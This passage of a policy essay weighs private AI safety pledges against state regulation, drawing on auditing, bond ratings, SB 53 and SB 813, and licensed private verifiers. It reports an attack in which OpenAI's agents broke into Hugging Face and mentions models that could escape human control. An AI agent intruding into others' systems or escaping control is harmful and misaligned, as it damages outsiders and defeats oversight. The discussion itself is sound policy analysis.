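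Many of the worst AI risks are of this kind. A biological weapon could harm people who had never used the model that helped make it. Hugging Face was harmed because OpenAI's agents broke into it, not because it had bought a faulty product. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders bear many of AI's risks but have little ability to examine or contest the decisions behind them.

This explanation predicts legal duties for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It predicts much less need for law where customers suffer most of the damage themselves and can see it. For example, a company whose coding model writes bad programs will lose sales even without regulation.

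The diamond trade, credit reporting and nuclear power all fit the pattern. Merchant law doesn't, because English courts took over the rules on bills of exchange even though lenders could refuse credit to anyone they distrusted. Responsible Care doesn't fit neatly either, since the program has stayed private although neighbors bear much of the harm. But it never replaced environmental law, and the neighbors did get a law that made plants disclose their toxic releases.

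Liability can sometimes protect outsiders without an inspector. If courts could make the developer in the example pay for all $400 million of damage, it would install the safeguard to save money. Insurers might then demand evidence of good safety practices before covering the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit coverage from developers that sell to the government. Liability has a limit, though, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth.

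Even an honest private order would have another problem, which Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call a "democratic deficit". Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They accept that engineers can write some safety rules without much public oversight. For example, a private institute published standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, and everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. But people disagree about how much AI risk to accept for faster innovation and what counts as algorithmic discrimination. Hadfield and Clark don't think companies should settle such questions, even with more members of the public on their committees.

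Harm to outsiders gives the state a good reason to act, but it is a poor predictor of when the state will do so. Consumers put up with false credit files for decades before Congress acted.

### Scandal and forestalling

When enforcement moves to the state depends partly on politics. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models how companies can use voluntary rules to prevent stricter laws. Companies first choose how much pollution to prevent voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organizing and lobbying for a law. If they do, the companies lobby against them and the government chooses a rule. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

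A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose a strict law is worth 100 to the public and a campaign for one always succeeds. If the campaign costs 60, the public gains a net 40, so companies can prevent it with a voluntary program worth 40. If the campaign costs more than 100, nobody will start one, and the companies don't have to do anything. If it costs only 10, the companies have to offer a program worth 90, which may cost them so much that they would rather risk legislation.

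Voluntary programs are therefore most likely when campaigning is neither very cheap nor very expensive. A scandal can make campaigning cheaper, because victims are ready to testify and newspapers supply free publicity. If the cost falls from 60 to 20, a program worth 40 is no longer enough to prevent a campaign. Audit firms faced something like this after Enron, when peer review no longer satisfied Congress.

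Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no law limited them at the time. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers treat as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. They used a statistical method to account for the possibility that pollution made people join such groups. But the government had just begun to publish each plant's releases, so companies may also have been protecting their reputations. The study can't fully separate that motive from fear of new laws.

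Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They found that companies' fairly modest environmental programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict laws, and that the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If people react to AI pledges in the same way, an industry-wide safety pact like the one that three state legislators proposed in September 2026 could weaken support for the laws those legislators also want. An accord that only six US companies have signed should weaken that support less.

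Maxwell and colleagues find that forestalling a law can benefit both sides, since the public gets cleaner air without paying for a campaign. But they assume that companies can't take back their promises. A factory that has installed cleaner machinery will probably keep using it, whereas an AI developer can delete a paragraph from its safety policy. If it does so after the campaign has ended, the public has lost both the promise and the chance of a law. The argument for accepting voluntary rules is therefore much weaker for pause pledges than for equipment a company has already bought.

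If AI companies make pledges to forestall regulation, they should promise more when strict laws seem likely and less when the threat fades. Two events fit this prediction. The White House accord of September 2026 came two months after the Hugging Face attack and shortly before an election, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge while the federal government was trying to stop state AI laws. Anthropic blamed competition for its decision, though, and the timing alone can't show otherwise.

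Several cases count against scandal as a general explanation for why enforcement moves to the state. The English courts took over merchant law without a scandal. Britain had one when Carillion collapsed but still hasn't passed its audit law. SB 53 became law ten months before the Hugging Face attack.

SB 53 also suggests that pledges can help legislation pass instead of forestalling it. The developers' earlier promises gave legislators a draft that most of the industry could accept, which probably made the law easier to pass but also helped keep it weak.

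California did pass another AI law after the attack, SB 813, which deals with private organizations that assess AI systems. The state senate had approved it 31 to 7 in January 2026, and no senator voted against the final version on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Some opponents may have changed their minds because of the attack. But legislators had also removed a proposed state commission from the bill, and weaker bills usually face less opposition.

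### Where the comparison may fail

Congress passed a stronger law after Enron's investors lost their savings. Learning from disasters this way works only if a country can recover from the first one. Some people fear AI accidents that would kill millions or leave humans unable to regain control, and fines or lost customers would matter little after that.

If one serious AI failure in 20 is irreversible and legislators act only after three failures, the chance that at least one of the three is irreversible is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Nobody knows the real figures, and experts disagree about whether such disasters are possible at all. Still, a small chance of permanent harm is a strong argument for checking models before release, as governments do with reactors. Small accidents can also teach a lot. Three Mile Island released little radiation but changed the nuclear industry.

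The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for checks of this kind and compared powerful models to airplanes. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

AI also changes much faster than the older trades did. Audit firms had a peer review every three years, and by 2010 INPO was evaluating each nuclear plant every two years. If a developer releases a major model every four months, an inspector who comes every two years will see one release in six. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. It also proposes automatic monitoring between full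 reviews.

Foreign competition is another difference. The American audit regulator can demand access to foreign audit firms because their clients want American investors. A government can set conditions for AI models sold in its country, but it has little control over a model that a foreign company trains and uses at home.

Chinese developers still have to follow rules. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. China's rules for AI services cover political content, discrimination, obscenity and other matters. They show that China can regulate AI in detail, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from rushing to build a model that could escape its control.

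Regulators may also know too little. Lord Mansfield could draw on the knowledge of London merchants by putting them on juries, but many of the people who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that build them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough engineers or give them good reasons to invent new tests. Li's theory suggests that private judges have an advantage here, because partners can punish bad conduct that both can see but neither could prove in court. An engineer at a rival lab might recognize a careless safety test at once, but the engineer's judgment is hard to trust because the rival lab might gain from a false accusation.

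Using private auditors wouldn't remove the technical problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. The paper says that the top two levels aren't feasible yet, including the fourth, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

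The speed of the legal change makes AI harder to compare with the other cases. Audit firms had run peer review for 25 years when Congress replaced it, which left a long record to judge, but private enforcement in AI had barely started when the law changed. The companies that made the White House pledges in 2023 also expected regulation to follow, which probably affected what they promised and how carefully they kept it. Their record therefore can't show how well purely private enforcement would have worked or how long it would have lasted.

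### Would early laws freeze bad standards?

One argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to test AI models well. If legislators write today's tests into law, companies may go on passing them long after the tests have stopped being useful. Bond ratings stayed in the brokers' capital rules for almost forty years. A threshold such as 10^26 computing operations could also become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

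According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic made a moderate version of this argument in 2024. It expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but said that the right standards weren't obvious and that companies, governments and researchers should try out a system first. By June 2026 it wanted binding rules.

Supporters of early laws can reply that a statute could require companies to test their models, report accidents and protect whistleblowers, but leave the testing methods to somebody who can change them faster. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. It also has the state's technology department recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

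Waiting can also entrench poor standards, as it did when the offshore drilling regulator adopted the oil industry's weak ones. And without a duty to report accidents, regulators may never get the evidence they are supposedly waiting for.

The worry about freezing standards is persuasive when a law would prescribe a particular test or safety score, but much less so for duties to report incidents or give inspectors access, which will probably remain useful however the technology changes. A law can stay flexible by letting developers choose and revise their own standards, but they can then choose easy ones.

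### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark propose a hybrid regime called a regulatory market. The government would choose a target, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show they meet it. Each car company would have to hire one of them. The private regulators would choose their own methods and could fine companies if the government authorized them to. The government would audit their results and could suspend or revoke their licenses.

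Companies could switch between regulators, which would then compete on price and convenience. Each regulator would have to meet the government's standard to keep its license, which is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract investment in better testing tools. They also think the system would help across borders. If Canada and Japan both licensed the same regulator, a company could satisfy both countries by hiring it, even if the two governments had never agreed on a common rule.

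For frontier AI, their main example is testing whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model was safe in this respect, and would raise the standard as attackers improved.

Governments can measure car safety by counting crashes, but they can't wait for biological attacks to measure AI safety. Suppose the clients of a good regulator together have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those of a bad regulator have a 1% chance. After five years, the good regulator has about a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the bad one about 95%, so their results would almost certainly look the same. The expert group would have to judge the testing methods instead, which requires much of the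 expertise that governments were assumed to lack.

The first version of SB 813 went much further than the law California passed. It would have protected a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified the model, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. Later drafts changed this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Legislators then dropped the presumption too.

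The final law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing bad ones. A verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive (2026) reports.

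*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further on independence. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. It also calls on governments to make audits a condition of some public contracts. Several of its authors work for organizations that test or evaluate AI systems and could gain business from such rules.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the judge | What approval brings | Who can remove the judge |
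|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond ratings before 2006 | Mostly the borrower | The borrower | Regulated buyers can own the bond | The SEC, without formal criteria |
| US auditing since 2002 | The audited company | Its audit committee | The company meets a legal duty | PCAOB |
| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer meets a legal duty | A licensing agency |
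| SB 813 | Often the developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | Relevant evidence in court | A state agency |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Open, with a search for alternatives to the developer | Rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Possible access to public contracts | A body modeled on PCAOB |

The first version of SB 813 came closest to repeating the mistake with bond ratings. If a developer expects to pay $30 million in damages, a certificate that grants immunity is worth $30 million to it, even if the certificate provides no useful information about safety. Under the final law, a good audit might reduce the expected damages by 10%, or $3 million. That gives the developer little incentive to seek out a dishonest verifier, but it also won't pay $5 million for an honest one without another reason to.

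Legislators could avoid this trade-off by requiring developers to buy audits without offering them immunity in return, so victims could still sue. But the verifiers would then have guaranteed business, as the rating agencies did, and the government would need a credible way to take that business away.

Price competition could make that harder. Dixit's lecture notes include a model of a private intermediary who sells information and can take a bribe to betray a client. The intermediary stays honest only if its future fees are worth more than the bribe. Suppose a favorable review is worth $100 million to a developer. Suppose also that the verifier discounts future profits at 10% a year and would lose only that client if caught. The verifier must then make at least $10 million a year in profit from the client for the lost business to match the largest bribe the developer would pay. If competition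 cuts that profit to $2 million, the client's future business is worth only $20 million, and a larger bribe could buy the review.

A license gives the verifier more to lose. If it has ten such clients and would lose all of them along with the license, it risks $200 million. It will refuse the $100 million as long as the chance of getting caught is at least one half.

But frontier AI may not have ten clients for each verifier. Having few developers makes private checking cheap, but it also makes each one a very important customer. If three verifiers divided nine developers equally, each developer would provide a third of its verifier's income. By the formula used earlier for audit firms, a patient verifier (d = 0.9) should then refuse to approve false claims only if the chance of being exposed and ruined is at least 37%. For Andersen, a chance of less than 1% was enough to justify refusing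 Enron, yet its Houston partners still gave in.

Verifiers would be less dependent on frontier developers if they also worked for banks, hospitals and other companies that use AI. A government could also collect a fee from all developers and assign the verifiers itself, so that an unhappy developer couldn't switch to another. Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch, because they think competition produces better methods. For dangers that seldom leave a visible record, the gain from that competition is probably smaller than the risk that developers will use it to find a lenient verifier.

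Publishing the results would provide another check. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes, would give evaluators a developer's full risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluators would publish their own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims, and would be largely free to report concerns about the company's conduct. PCAOB inspectors can't publish their criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year.
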